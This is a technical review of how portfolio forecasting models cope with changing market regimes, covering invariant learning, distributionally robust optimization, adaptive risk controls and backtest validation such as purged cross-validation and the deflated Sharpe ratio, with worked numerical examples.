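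The benchmark in that test also held a fifth of its money in oil, while the regime portfolio held almost none. The regime portfolio averaged 26% in shares, 22% each in bonds and gold, and 29% in the dollar, close to an equal split of the four. Much of the gain may have come from leaving out oil. Comparing the regime portfolio with one that always held those average weights would separate this effect from the benefit of reacting to regimes, but Boukardagha does not do this. The drawdowns also look too small, since the study gives 14.6% for the S&P 500, which fell by almost 19% between February and April 2025.

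Alzahrani reports a largest drawdown of 9.3%, compared with 14.1% for the best-performing benchmark, a portfolio based on the assets' market values. Changing one setting at a time, such as the number of regimes or the limit on trading, gave eight other versions with drawdowns between 10.0% and 11.8%. Because the published version was the best of nine, about 11% is a more realistic estimate of the drawdown the method would have had. That is still lower than the benchmark's, but the comparison covers a single six-year period.

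The quantile-targeting test is the most informative because it is long and includes four crises, and it shows the smallest gain. The cautious portfolio had a volatility of 7.6%, against 9.2% for a portfolio with fixed weights, but it returned almost a percentage point less a year. Its largest drawdown was almost the same (21.3% against 21.4%). Its Sharpe ratio was slightly lower than the fixed portfolio's in both the calmest fifth of days (0.47 against 0.55) and the most volatile fifth (0.57 against 0.59), so its overall lead must have come mainly from the days in between.

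Baruník and colleagues emphasize a different comparison, between their cautious portfolio and one that reduces its risk when market volatility rises. The cautious portfolio did better when volatility was high (0.57 against 0.39) and worse when it was low (0.47 against 0.78). They argue that an investor cannot choose which holdings to cut from market volatility alone, because a turbulent market makes large losses much more likely for some holdings than for others. Their cautious portfolio did make its largest cuts to the holdings with the worst recent losses. When they scaled each holding by its own volatility instead, much of the cautious portfolio's advantage disappeared.

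CRAFT performed poorly even though the simulated data contained three recurring regimes. Sampling from all past futures with equal probability gave the lowest error. With at most 234 observations, errors in identifying the regimes apparently outweighed the benefit of knowing about them. CRAFT reproduced the correlations between assets better than equal-probability sampling did, but none of its differences from a simpler search for similar paths was statistically significant.

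### Training a separate model each month

Regimes are unnecessary if a model can learn the current relation from current data alone. Jagannathan, Liao and Neuhierl, in *Robust Stock Index Return Predictions Using Deep Learning*, fit a new neural network every month to the returns and characteristics of many companies in that month. This seems to avoid old data entirely, but it runs into the problem that a single month contains only one market return. As the number of companies grows, the network's output for company $i$ approaches

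$$\beta_{i,t-1}'\,f_t$$

where $\beta_{i,t-1}$ lists the company's exposures to common factors and $f_t$ lists what those factors happened to return that month. The network learns the product of exposure and luck, as the regression on beta did.

Jagannathan and colleagues therefore use the networks only to estimate the exposures. They then average the companies' ratios of book value to market price, using the exposures as weights, and call the result $g_t$. An ordinary regression over time links this average to the market's next return:

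$$y_{t+1} = \rho_0 + \rho_g g_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Estimating $g_t$ requires data on many companies but not a long history. Estimating $\rho_0$ and $\rho_g$ still requires a long history, as they acknowledge, and they found that keeping the two coefficients constant gave better forecasts than letting them drift. The method can therefore adapt quickly to changes in companies' exposures, but it adapts slowly to changes in the reward for those exposures, which is the harder problem for a model that has learned to favour risky shares.

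They also derive a standard error for the forecast, one part of which shrinks as the history grows and another as the number of companies grows. The resulting interval describes uncertainty about the expected return, but an investor could easily mistake it for a range of likely returns. If the expected return for next month is 0.5% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1% to 1.1%. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 4.5%, the actual return will fall outside this interval about nine times out of ten.

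### Judging a distribution forecast

A forecast distribution is calibrated if events happen as often as it implies. For instance, returns should fall inside its 90% intervals 90% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. CRAFT's intervals contained 90.7% of outcomes and the simpler search's contained 88.9%, but with 18 dates and three assets, they differ by only one outcome in 54.

Forecasts of the worst losses are the hardest to check. Over six years of monthly forecasts, only three or four returns should fall in the worst 5% of the forecast distribution. If such losses were twice as common as forecast, a standard test at the 5% significance level would miss the error more than half the time.

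A forecast can also be calibrated on average but of little use. In the two-state example, the market loses more than 10% in about 2.8% of months. A forecaster who always gives that probability is calibrated on average, but the true chance is 0.8% after a calm month and 6.6% after a turbulent one. Checking calibration separately after calm and turbulent months would reveal the error.

The log score rewards forecasts that are both calibrated and specific. It is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the return that occurred, so higher is better. When the market in the example first fell 5%, the conditional forecast scored −3.82 and the long-run distribution −3.47. In the second month, the scores were −3.54 and −3.47. If the market fell another 5% in the third month, the conditional forecast would score −3.30, ahead of the long-run distribution. A test therefore needs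 to contain several switches, or the result will depend heavily on how many it happened to include.

A model can score better by forecasting something the investor has no use for. Boukardagha chooses the number of regimes by the log score on recent data, minus a penalty for complexity. The scored data include each asset's 60-day volatility and 20-day average return, as well as its daily return. Because 60-day volatility barely changes from one day to the next, regimes that track it closely will score well even if they don't help predict future returns.

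The rule that turns forecasts into holdings can also matter more than the forecasts. When Alzahrani generated scenarios without regard to the regime, the largest drawdown rose from 9.3% to 11.3%. Keeping the regimes but choosing the portfolio without CVaR raised it from 9.3% to 14.6%.

CAST is a more extreme case. Its trading rule normally includes a penalty that grows with forecast uncertainty. Without that penalty, trading on the same forecasts turned $1,000 into $200 on American shares and $240 on Chinese ones, even with no trading costs. The system's small drawdowns evidently came more from trading little than from its forecasts.

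Trading costs can cancel the benefit of a forecast that changes too often. Boukardagha also tested a version that used the most similar past days instead of regimes. It had a respectable Sharpe ratio of 1.81, but it replaced 57% of the portfolio on an average day, compared with 0.8% for the regime version. The reported returns appear to leave out trading costs. If every purchase and sale cost 0.1% of its value, trading would cost about 29% of the portfolio's value a year for the version based on similar days and about 0.4% for the regime version.

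## Training for stability across periods and against bad cases

Conditional forecasts help only if an investor can tell what kind of market they are in. Other methods don't require this because they are designed to do acceptably in any of several kinds of market. Some keep only the relations that held in every past period. Others choose the portfolio that does best in the worst plausible case, or cut exposure after losses.

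### Relations that hold in every period

Invariant learning treats each period of history as a separate environment and looks for predictors whose relation to returns is the same in all of them. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, write the linear version as

$$y^{(e)} = b_S'\,x_S^{(e)} + \varepsilon^{(e)}$$

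where $e$ labels the environment. The set of useful predictors $S$ and their coefficients $b_S$ must be the same in every environment, and the noise must be uncorrelated with those predictors. Everything else may change.

Beta fails this test in the three-asset example. Its slope is +12% in one period and −20% in the other, so no single coefficient fits both, and the rule drops it. The model has no other predictors, so it then forecasts the same return for all three assets. An investor who then splits their money equally loses 20% in the bad period, instead of the 30% they would lose by holding only C.

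If the true premium is positive and the bad period was only bad luck, the equal split has a lower expected return than C. With a premium of 6%, C has an expected excess return of 9% and the equal split has 6%, so an investor willing to bear C's risk gives up three percentage points of expected return a year by choosing the equal split.

Such mistakes are likely because about 20% of five-year slopes are negative even with a constant premium of 6%. The chance of at least one negative slope is 67% in five such periods and 89% in ten, so a strict rule is more likely to reject a constant premium when it is applied to more periods.

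A predictor can also be useful without being stable. In Gu and colleagues' example of telling cows from camels in photographs, 95% of the cows from one source stand on grass, compared with 70% from another. An invariance rule would discard the background because these percentages differ, even though grass is still a good clue. It would also discard a published pattern whose return had fallen from 1% to 0.4% a month.

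### Decision trees that compare periods

DeLise (2024), in *Era Splitting*, applied the idea to decision trees, which forecast returns by repeatedly dividing shares into two groups, such as those with betas above and below 1. An ordinary tree chooses the division that most reduces the squared error in all the data together. Era splitting calculates the reduction separately within each period, or era, and averages the results. Directional era splitting looks only at which group did better, and scores a division by

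$$D = \frac{1}{M}\left|\sum_{j=1}^{M} d_j\right|$$

where $M$ is the number of eras and $d_j$ is +1 or −1, depending on which group had the higher return in era $j$.

Suppose half the shares have a beta of 0.5 and half have a beta of 1.5. Splitting the shares by beta reduces the mean squared error by a quarter of the squared difference between the two groups' average returns. The table compares this split with one based on a steadier predictor.

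| Division by | Difference in each era | Ordinary score | Era splitting | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | +12, −20 | 4 | 68 | 0 |
| Steadier predictor | +5, +5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 1 |

The directional version does not split on beta, but plain era splitting scores it even higher than an ordinary tree does. This is because beta separates the shares well within each era, and averaging the reductions across eras does not account for the change in sign of beta's relationship with returns.

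This may partly explain DeLise's results on data from Numerai, a hedge fund that gives outsiders disguised data on thousands of shares and collects their forecasts. DeLise trained on four eras of about four years each and tested on a fifth. The average weekly correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.0236 for ordinary trees, 0.0203 for era splitting and 0.0265 for the directional version. Each figure is the best test result from 15 random settings, so all three are biased upward.

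The directional score also ignores the size of the differences, so a predictor can score well by chance. A worthless predictor has the same sign in all four eras 12.5% of the time, so if all 244 of DeLise's predictors were worthless, about 30 would still get a perfect score. A constant market premium of 6% would have the same sign in all four eras only about 36% of the time.

Directional era splitting classified 96% of test cases correctly, compared with 52% for ordinary trees, on artificial data with a stable pattern hidden behind misleading shortcuts. It therefore works well when a stable relation exists and is strong, but relations in share returns are much weaker.

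### Features that do not depend on the date

*InvariantStock* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) looks for stable predictors by comparing two neural networks. Both forecast returns from the same selected features, but only one also receives the month and year. A third network selects the features, and training adjusts it to make the two forecasts agree. If the date adds nothing to the forecast, their relation to returns presumably doesn't depend on the period. The selected features must also be enough to reconstruct the full set, which discourages the network from keeping too few.

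| Market and period | Portfolio | Return per year | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2020 to October 2022 | InvariantStock | 83.2% | 18.8% |
| | Similar network, no feature selection | 0.6% | 30.5% |
| | Equal amounts of all shares | 12.6% | 28.3% |
| United States, 2021 to January 2024 | InvariantStock | 58.1% | 31.1% |
| | Similar network, no feature selection | 9.5% | 44.6% |
| | Dow Jones index | 8.1% | 21.9% |

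The small drawdown in China depends on how the model treats features. When Cao and colleagues gave features graded weights instead of keeping or dropping them, the correlation between forecast and actual rankings stayed at 0.10, but the drawdown rose to 47.5%.

The American return is even harder to attribute to stable relations. The rank correlation there was only 0.002, so the forecasts were almost useless for ranking the shares, and the profit probably came from a few extreme picks or from luck. The American data contained only six features, all based on prices or trading volume. In China, where 26 features were available, the method mostly kept company fundamentals and dropped prices. That choice makes sense, because the relation between recent gains and beta changes sign with the market. But Cao and colleagues concede that dropping price data can also reduce predictive power.

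### Why stable relations are hard to find

Stable predictors are hard to find when there are many candidates. A set of 36 company characteristics, for example, has about 69 billion subsets. Gu and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no fast method can find the stable subsets in every case, even with linear relations, two environments and unlimited data. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solution it can quickly check.

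The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition has three parts, at least one of which must hold, so there are seven ways to satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create a predictor for each of these ways. The predictors are uncorrelated in one environment, while in the other, predictors for contradictory choices are correlated. One extra predictor ensures that any stable set covers every condition. A set of predictors then has the same coefficients in both environments exactly when it represents a solution to the puzzle, so a fast method for finding stable predictors would also solve 3SAT quickly.

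This is a worst-case result, and real share data may be easier. A forecaster with ten predictors can simply check all 1,023 sets. For larger problems, Gu and colleagues propose a compromise that penalizes unstable predictors instead of banning them:

$$\min_b\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{(y-b'x)^2} + \gamma\sum_j w_j\,|b_j|$$

The bar denotes an average over all environments, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $w_j$ measures how much the coefficient of predictor $j$ varies between environments.

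Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated and scaled to have a variance of 1. A predictor with slopes of +12 and −20 has an average slope of −4, and each slope is 16 away from that average, so $w_j$ is 16. The penalty shrinks the coefficient towards zero by $16\gamma$ and removes it once $\gamma$ reaches 0.25. With the same $\gamma$, a predictor with slopes of 5 and 3 keeps a coefficient of 3.75. A forecaster can therefore discard a relation that reverses and keep one that has only weakened.

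Gu and colleagues tested this on the daily returns of two property companies, American Tower and Simon Property Group. They trained on two 100-day periods starting in August 2018 and tested on four later ones, beginning around March 2020. In the worst test period, their method's R-squared was 0.131 for American Tower and 0.048 for Simon. Seven of the eight corresponding scores for four rival methods were negative.

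However, the predictors included other companies' returns on the same day, so an investor could not have traded on these forecasts. They are more useful for hedging. Gu and colleagues also subtracted each period's average return before fitting the model, which removes the market premium. The test therefore shows that some relations between shares persisted through the pandemic, but not whether the reward for risk did.

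### The worst case near the training data

Distributionally robust optimization keeps the risky predictors but assumes that the future may be somewhat worse than the past. It chooses the portfolio $w$ that solves

$$\min_w\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\delta}\;E_Q[-w'r]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of returns $r$ in the training data, $Q$ is a possible future distribution, and $D$ measures the distance between them. The inner maximum is a portfolio's expected loss under the worst distribution within radius $\delta$ of $P$, and the outer minimum selects the portfolio for which this loss is smallest. Setting $\delta = 0$ amounts to assuming that future returns will follow the training distribution exactly, while a very large $\delta$ makes no risky asset worth holding. One way to choose a radius between these extremes is to validate on several market periods.

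Suppose an investor has five years of data on assets C and A. Their forecast excess returns are 18% and 6%, and their volatilities are 24% and 8%. The standard errors of the forecasts are then 10.7 and 3.6 points. If the radius allows average returns up to $k$ standard errors below the forecast, the worst-case forecasts are:

| $k$ | C | A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| 1.5 | 1.9% | 0.6% |
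| 2 | −3.5% | −1.2% |

The ranking reverses once $k$ exceeds about 1.7, but both forecasts turn negative at the same point because the assets have the same Sharpe ratio. The investor therefore switches from C straight to cash and never chooses A. At $k$ = 2, they avoid the 30% loss on C, but if the premium is really 6%, they give up C's expected 9% a year.

A safer asset with a better Sharpe ratio would change this. If A's forecast were 8%, the investor would choose A for any $k$ between about 1.4 and 2.2.

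The same adjustment can be written as a Kullback–Leibler radius. For normal monthly returns with known volatility, lowering the mean by $k$ standard errors gives a radius of $k^2/2n$, where $n$ is the number of months. With 60 months and $k = 2$, the radius is 0.033. C's −30% return was about 4.5 standard errors below its forecast, which corresponds to a radius of 0.17. The smaller radius would have been enough to avoid the loss, even though no distribution within it was as bad as what happened.

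### What the worst case leaves out

The protection depends on what is allowed to get worse. Costa and Iyengar (2022), in *Distributionally Robust End-to-End Portfolio Construction*, train a forecasting model and a portfolio rule together, judging them mainly by the portfolio's return per unit of volatility. Each week, the rule solves

$$\min_z\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(\delta)}\;f(z,p)-\gamma\,\hat y'z$$

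where $z$ is the portfolio, $\hat y$ the list of return forecasts and $\gamma$ the investor's appetite for return. The function $f$ is the variance of the portfolio's forecast errors over the past 104 weeks. Instead of giving every week the same probability, the inner maximum picks the probabilities $p$ that make this variance largest, within the radius $\delta$. Costa and Iyengar rewrite the problem as a single minimization, so that gradient descent can learn $\delta$ along with the other parameters.

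This worst case makes the portfolio look riskier but leaves the return forecasts unchanged. A constant error also adds nothing to the variance, so a model that overestimated C by the same amount every week would incur no extra penalty. The method therefore protects more against underestimated volatility than against a reversed slope.

Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, describe how to learn stress scenarios by transforming historical data. Applied to a portfolio, their approach solves

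$$\min_w\;\max_T\;E\left[-w'T(r)-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert T(r)-r\rVert^2\right]$$

The function $T$ turns each historical set of returns into a worse one. A penalty on the size of the change replaces the fixed radius, and a larger $\lambda$ allows larger changes. For complicated problems, a neural network learns $T$ and can then generate as many stress scenarios as the investor wants.

For a simple portfolio, the answer has an exact formula. The worst transformation is $T(r) = r - \lambda w$, which lowers each asset's return in proportion to the amount held. The best response is to maximize

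$$w'\mu-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\mu$ lists the forecasts. With $\lambda$ = 0.36 and forecasts of 6%, 12% and 18%, the investor puts a sixth of their money in A, a third in B and half in C. The loss in the bad period is 23.3%, compared with 30% for C alone, and the training return falls from 18% to 14%. Doubling $\lambda$ halves every holding and puts the rest in cash.

This portfolio still holds more of C than of A because the penalty treats a one-point fall as equally unusual for both. Measuring each change relative to the asset's volatility would fix this. The holdings of A, B and C would then be in the ratio 6:3:2, and a fully invested portfolio would lose 16.4%. So the choice of distance can matter as much as the size of the radius.

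### Robust reinforcement learning

Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, apply the worst-case idea to traders that learn by trial and error. Q-learning estimates the value of taking action $a$ in state $x$, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting well afterwards. The robust version is

$$Q(x,a)=\inf_{P\in B_\varepsilon(x,a)}E_P\left[r(x,a,x')+\gamma\max_b Q(x',b)\right]$$

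where $x'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is now the discount factor, and $B_\varepsilon(x,a)$ contains the distributions of the next state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the estimated one. The distance is a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

In a one-month example without smoothing, suppose a trader can hold the market, hold cash or sell the market short, and expects the market to return 0.8%. With a radius of 0.5%, the worst-case return from holding the market is 0.3%, so the trader holds it. With a radius of 1%, the worst-case returns are −0.2% from holding the market and −1.8% from selling it short, so the trader stays in cash. The radius creates a range of positive and negative forecasts that are too weak to act on.

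In the full problem, the worst case can occur every month, so a radius of 0.5% a month guards against a permanent shortfall of roughly 6% a year. That may be more caution than an investor wants.

The smoothing can have the opposite effect because it pulls the worst case towards a reference distribution, which Lu and colleagues fit to the training data in their financial applications. In a simple example without market data, smoothing produced the wrong worst case when the reference distribution gave little probability to the harmful outcomes. A reference distribution fitted only to calm years could similarly understate a crash.

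The training procedure also calculates the worst case from one observed outcome at a time, which tends to make actions look better than they should. In an S&P 500 experiment, Lu and colleagues found that this bias was small compared with the penalty for uncertainty, especially for traders who held the index instead of selling it short.

### Corrections after forecast errors

Another approach leaves the model alone and reacts to its mistakes. Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 to keep forecast intervals reliable when the data change. Ordinary conformal prediction makes an interval wide enough to have covered, say, 90% of past forecast errors. If the market becomes more turbulent, that interval is too narrow. The adaptive version changes the share of past errors it leaves out, $a_t$, after every forecast:

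$$a_{t+1}=a_t+g\,(0.10-\text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the return fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With $g$ = 0.01, each miss lowers $a_t$ by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises $a_t$ by 0.1 percentage points.

Starting from $a_1$ = 10%, the share of misses over $T$ days is guaranteed to be within $91/T$ of 10%, whatever the market does. After 2,500 days, or about ten years, that margin is 3.6 percentage points. After 20 days, it is so wide that the guarantee rules nothing out. If a crash begins with five misses in a row, the interval still covers only 94.5% of past errors, nearly all of which may come from calmer days. The long-run guarantee doesn't ensure useful intervals either, since it would be satisfied by intervals that are infinitely wide on nine days out of ten and empty on the tenth.

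An investor can control CVaR in a similar way by adjusting exposure. Let $L_t$ be the portfolio's loss in month $t$, and choose any threshold $q$. The average over time of

$$s_t=q+\frac{\max(L_t-q,\,0)}{0.05}$$

is never less than the average loss in the worst 5% of months. Keeping the average of $s_t$ near a target $C$ therefore keeps CVaR from going far above it. A simple rule for the fraction $e_t$ invested in the market is

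$$e_{t+1}=\min\bigl(1,\;e_t+\eta\,(C-s_t)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment, and the investor holds only cash if $e_t$ is negative.

Suppose $q$ = 4%, $C$ = 8% and $\eta$ = 0.25, and the market falls 10% in each of three months. The investor starts fully invested and loses 10% in the first month. Exposure then drops to 71% in the second month and 56% in the third, so the losses shrink to 7.1% and 5.7%. Over the three months, the investor loses 21%, compared with 27% for someone who stayed fully invested. Exposure ends at 49% and rises by one percentage point after each month without a large loss, so returning to full investment takes more than four years.

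If the market never falls more than 30% in a month, this rule guarantees a CVaR of at most 10.2% over 35 years. Over one year, the limit is 84%, which is too high to offer useful protection. A higher $\eta$ would cut exposure faster in a crash, but it would also react more to isolated bad months.

### Comparison with simply holding less

Holding part of the money in cash could provide much of this protection. In the three-asset example it could provide all of it, because the market is the only source of return. The 6:3:2 portfolio has the same returns as one with 55% in C and the rest in cash. Robust methods can do better than holding cash only if assets differ in more than their exposure to the market.

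Costa and Iyengar's test on 20 large American shares, which ran from January 2013 to October 2021, allows a fairer comparison. The table adds a version of each ordinary portfolio that holds enough cash to match the robust portfolio's volatility, assuming that cash earned nothing.

| Forecasts | Portfolio | Return per year | Volatility | Return / volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the portfolio rule | Ordinary | 23.4% | 18.8% | 1.24 |
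| | Robust | 20.1% | 15.5% | 1.30 |
| | Ordinary plus cash (calculated) | 19.3% | 15.5% | 1.24 |
| Fixed in advance | Ordinary | 13.4% | 15.3% | 0.88 |
| | Robust | 12.9% | 12.8% | 1.01 |
| | Ordinary plus cash (calculated) | 11.2% | 12.8% | 0.88 |

The robust portfolios returned 0.8 and 1.7 percentage points a year more than the ordinary ones with cash added. The robust portfolios had to be fully invested at all times, so their lower volatility came from choosing different shares.

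However, the advantage is small enough to be luck. With less than nine years of data, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.34. Even if the ordinary and robust portfolios' returns had a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their ratios would have a standard error of about 0.15, which is larger than either lead. Holding equal amounts of all 20 shares gave a ratio of 1.05, better than the robust portfolio with fixed forecasts. With fixed forecasts, learning the radius from the data lowered the ratio from 1.01 to 0.99. The market also mostly rose during the test period, so the results provide little evidence of how the portfolios would perform in a long fall.

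The exposure rule for CVaR has no advantage over a constant mix during the crash itself. An investor who always kept 76% in the market would also have lost 21% in those three months. The rule allows the investor to be fully invested before the crash but leaves them only about half invested when the recovery begins. It therefore does better than a constant mix only if large losses tend to be followed by more losses, or at least by poor returns.

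## Validating a model across market periods

Before investing, a forecaster can check whether a model depends on one market period by fitting and testing it on different stretches of history. But some ways of dividing the data make a worthless model look excellent, and others hide that training on different years would have reversed the model's recommendations.

### Why random splits mislead

In ordinary cross-validation, the forecaster splits the rows of a dataset at random into, say, five folds. The forecaster fits the model on four folds and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until every fold has been the test set. The procedure assumes that the rows are independent draws from one distribution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) calls a bold assumption for financial markets.

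Random cross-validation fails partly because outcomes overlap. Suppose a model forecasts the market's return over the next 12 months, and the dataset has one row per month. The outcomes for January and February share 11 of their 12 months. If February is in the test fold and January and March are in the training data, the average of the January and March outcomes closely estimates February's. With independent monthly returns of variance $\sigma^2$, this estimate has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, compared with a variance of $12\sigma^2$ for the outcome. The R-squared is therefore 1 − 1/12, or 0.92. A flexible model can come close to that score even if it cannot forecast returns, because it can use any predictor that changes slowly enough to identify neighbouring months.

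Shared market moves cause a similar problem. If the predictors for the 500 shares described earlier include an interest rate that differs from month to month, a decision tree can learn each month's market return from the 400 shares in the training folds and apply it to the other 100. With a market volatility of 16%, it would score about 0.2 on monthly returns, again with no ability to forecast. Keeping all the rows from one month in the same fold prevents this.

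### Walk-forward testing

A walk-forward test simulates what an investor could have done. The forecaster fits the model on one stretch of data, tests it on the next, moves both stretches forward and repeats. *LSTM-ARIMA as a Hybrid Approach in Algorithmic Investment Strategies* (2024) uses 1,000 trading days for training, 250 for validation and 250 for testing.

This method is good at revealing a pattern that has faded, because the model does worse in the later test windows. But there is only one historical sequence of windows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* objects that the method validates a model in only one market situation. That is too harsh if there are many test windows, but it is a fair criticism of how forecasters choose settings, because in the scheme above they use a single year of validation data each time.

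A walk-forward test can also include several falls and still make a risky model look good. Suppose the market's excess return is +12% in 17 of 20 test years and −20% in the other three. The three falls are far enough apart that no four-year training window contains two of them. A window with one fall still averages +4%, so the model from the three-asset example buys C every year.

| Portfolio | Average year | Worst year |
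|---|---|---|
| C, chosen by the model | 10.8% | −30% |
| Equal amounts of A, B and C | 7.2% | −20% |
| A alone | 3.6% | −10% |

On average, the model beats an equal split by 3.6 points a year, and the entire gain comes from holding 50% more market exposure. Reporting the worst year beside the average shows the downside of that exposure.

The worst year also needs a point of comparison, because it tends to be worse in longer tests. With a constant premium of 6% and a volatility of 16%, the worst of 20 years would average about −24%, so the −20% in this example is unremarkable.

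### Purging, embargoes and combined folds

Cross-validation can use the data more fully than a walk-forward test if the folds are unbroken blocks of time and the forecaster removes overlaps between training and test data. Purging deletes training rows whose outcomes overlap in time with those in the test block. With monthly data and 12-month outcomes, it deletes 11 months on each side of the block. If five years of data are split into five one-year blocks, testing on the middle one leaves only 26 of the other 48 months for training. An embargo deletes more training rows after the test block, because predictors such as volatility may still be close to their values in the test. *skfolio* (2025) describes a Python library that offers purging, embargoes and walk-forward tests.

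*Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) purges five days on each side of its test intervals. It notes that this kind of cross-validation sometimes trains a model on data from after the test period, which no investor could do, so some of its analyses train only on earlier data. Purging also cannot help if all the blocks come from the same regime, such as five years of rising prices in which high-beta shares earn more in every block.

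Combinatorial purged cross-validation, which López de Prado introduced in 2018, tests on several blocks at once. With $N$ blocks, of which $k$ serve as the test each time, the numbers of splits and of complete simulated histories, or paths, are

$$\binom{N}{k}\ \text{splits}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{k}{N}\binom{N}{k}\ \text{paths}$$

*Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) divides its data into ten blocks and tests on eight at a time, which gives 45 splits and 36 paths. It purges 21 days and adds an embargo of the same length. Each model trains on only the other two blocks, or about three and a half years of data.

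Training on so little data can show whether a model depends on its training period. Suppose two of ten blocks are falling markets at −20% a year and eight are rising markets at +12%. Of the 45 possible pairs of training blocks, 28 contain only rising markets and lead the model to favour C. The other 17 contain at least one falling market and lead it to favour A. With eight blocks for training and two for testing, every training set would have a positive average return, and all 45 models would favour C.

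The 36 paths all cover the same period of roughly 20 years, so they are not independent histories. An average market return over 20 years has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, and building more paths from the same data does not reduce it.

*Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) reports that a 2024 comparison found the combinatorial method better at limiting overfitting, although walk-forward testing remains the industry standard for realistic simulation. Analysts can use both, the combinatorial method to see how much a recommendation depends on the training years and a walk-forward test to estimate what an investor might have earned.

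### Holding out a whole regime

A more direct test is to leave an entire regime out of the training data and then test the model on it. In the three-asset example, when the model is fitted without the falling period, its forecasts for that period have a correlation of −1 with returns, which reveals the sign error.

If the forecaster picks a test period because the market fell in it, a model that favours high-beta stocks is almost bound to fail. The test is still worth running because it measures how much the investor could lose, but it is weak evidence that the model is wrong about expected returns.

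Validation is more informative when the held-out regime is defined by something investors could observe beforehand. In the data of Antoniou and colleagues, for example, a model fitted only to months after pessimism would give the wrong sign for the relationship between risk and return in months after optimism. A falling market does not explain that reversal, so the forecaster has good reason to add sentiment to the model and not just reduce holdings.

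Each market period can serve as a clean test only once, because a forecaster who keeps adjusting a model until it performs well on 2008 data has in effect trained it on that data.

### Choosing among many strategies

Even a well-designed test becomes misleading when a forecaster runs it on many strategies and reports the best. If $N$ independent strategies are all worthless, the highest Sharpe ratio among them is on average about

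$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

where $V$ is the variance of the ratios across strategies, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, $e$ is about 2.718 and $c$ is about 0.577. For 100 strategies, the bracket is 2.53. Over five years, luck alone gives an annual Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, so the best of the 100 has a ratio of about 1.1.

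Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013) warn in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that a few trials are enough to find a strategy with a high simulated Sharpe ratio. By the formula above, the best of 45 worthless strategies has an expected ratio of 1 over five years. With 100 strategies, the test would have to last 6.4 years to bring that expected ratio down to 1.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turn this into a correction that also allows for returns that are not normally distributed:

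$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\,\widehat{SR}+\frac{g_4-1}{4}\,\widehat{SR}^2}}\right)$$

Here $\widehat{SR}$ is the best strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, $T$ is the number of periods, $g_3$ is the skewness of the strategy's returns, and $g_4$ is their kurtosis. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common.

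Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 60 months. If returns are normal and the strategies' ratios vary as much as luck alone would make them, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.78, well below the usual threshold of 0.95. It would be above 0.99 if the forecaster had tried only that one strategy. The deflated ratio is a demanding standard because it tests whether the true ratio exceeds 1.13 rather than zero. The best of 100 worthless strategies would reach 1.5 only about 4% of the time.

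The correction also requires an accurate count of independent trials. Forecasters often forget to count the versions they abandoned, and 100 variants of one idea may amount to only a few independent trials.

The correction also does not protect against a period that favoured every strategy. Suppose all 100 strategies pick high-beta shares, and a rising market gives them Sharpe ratios that average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Because the ratios vary so little, $SR_0$ is just 0.25. The best strategy, with a ratio of about 1.0, then gets a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95, although its profit came entirely from the market.

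In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) evaluate the process of selecting a strategy rather than a single selected strategy. Their method divides the history into an even number of blocks and picks the best strategy on every possible half of the blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen strategy does worse than the median strategy on the other half. If all the strategies are worthless, it should be about 50%.

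Dependence on one period can also raise this probability. Suppose the strategies are holding A, B or C in the earlier example, where two of the ten blocks are falling markets. There are 252 ways to choose five blocks for one half. In 112 of them, both falling markets are in the same half, and the strategy that did best in one half does worst in the other. The probability is therefore 44%, even though the returns contain no noise to overfit. If only one of the ten blocks were a falling market, C would do best in every half and the probability would be zero. A low probability is therefore weak evidence that a strategy is reliable when the history contains only one crisis.

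*Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) objects that the test halves are highly correlated with one another. In the ten-block example, two halves share two or three blocks on average, so 252 comparisons provide far less information than 252 independent tests. The method also cannot determine whether an individual strategy is overfitted. According to *Research uncovers new sources of financial model risk*, the method's developers acknowledge that a group with a high probability of overfitting may still contain some good strategies.

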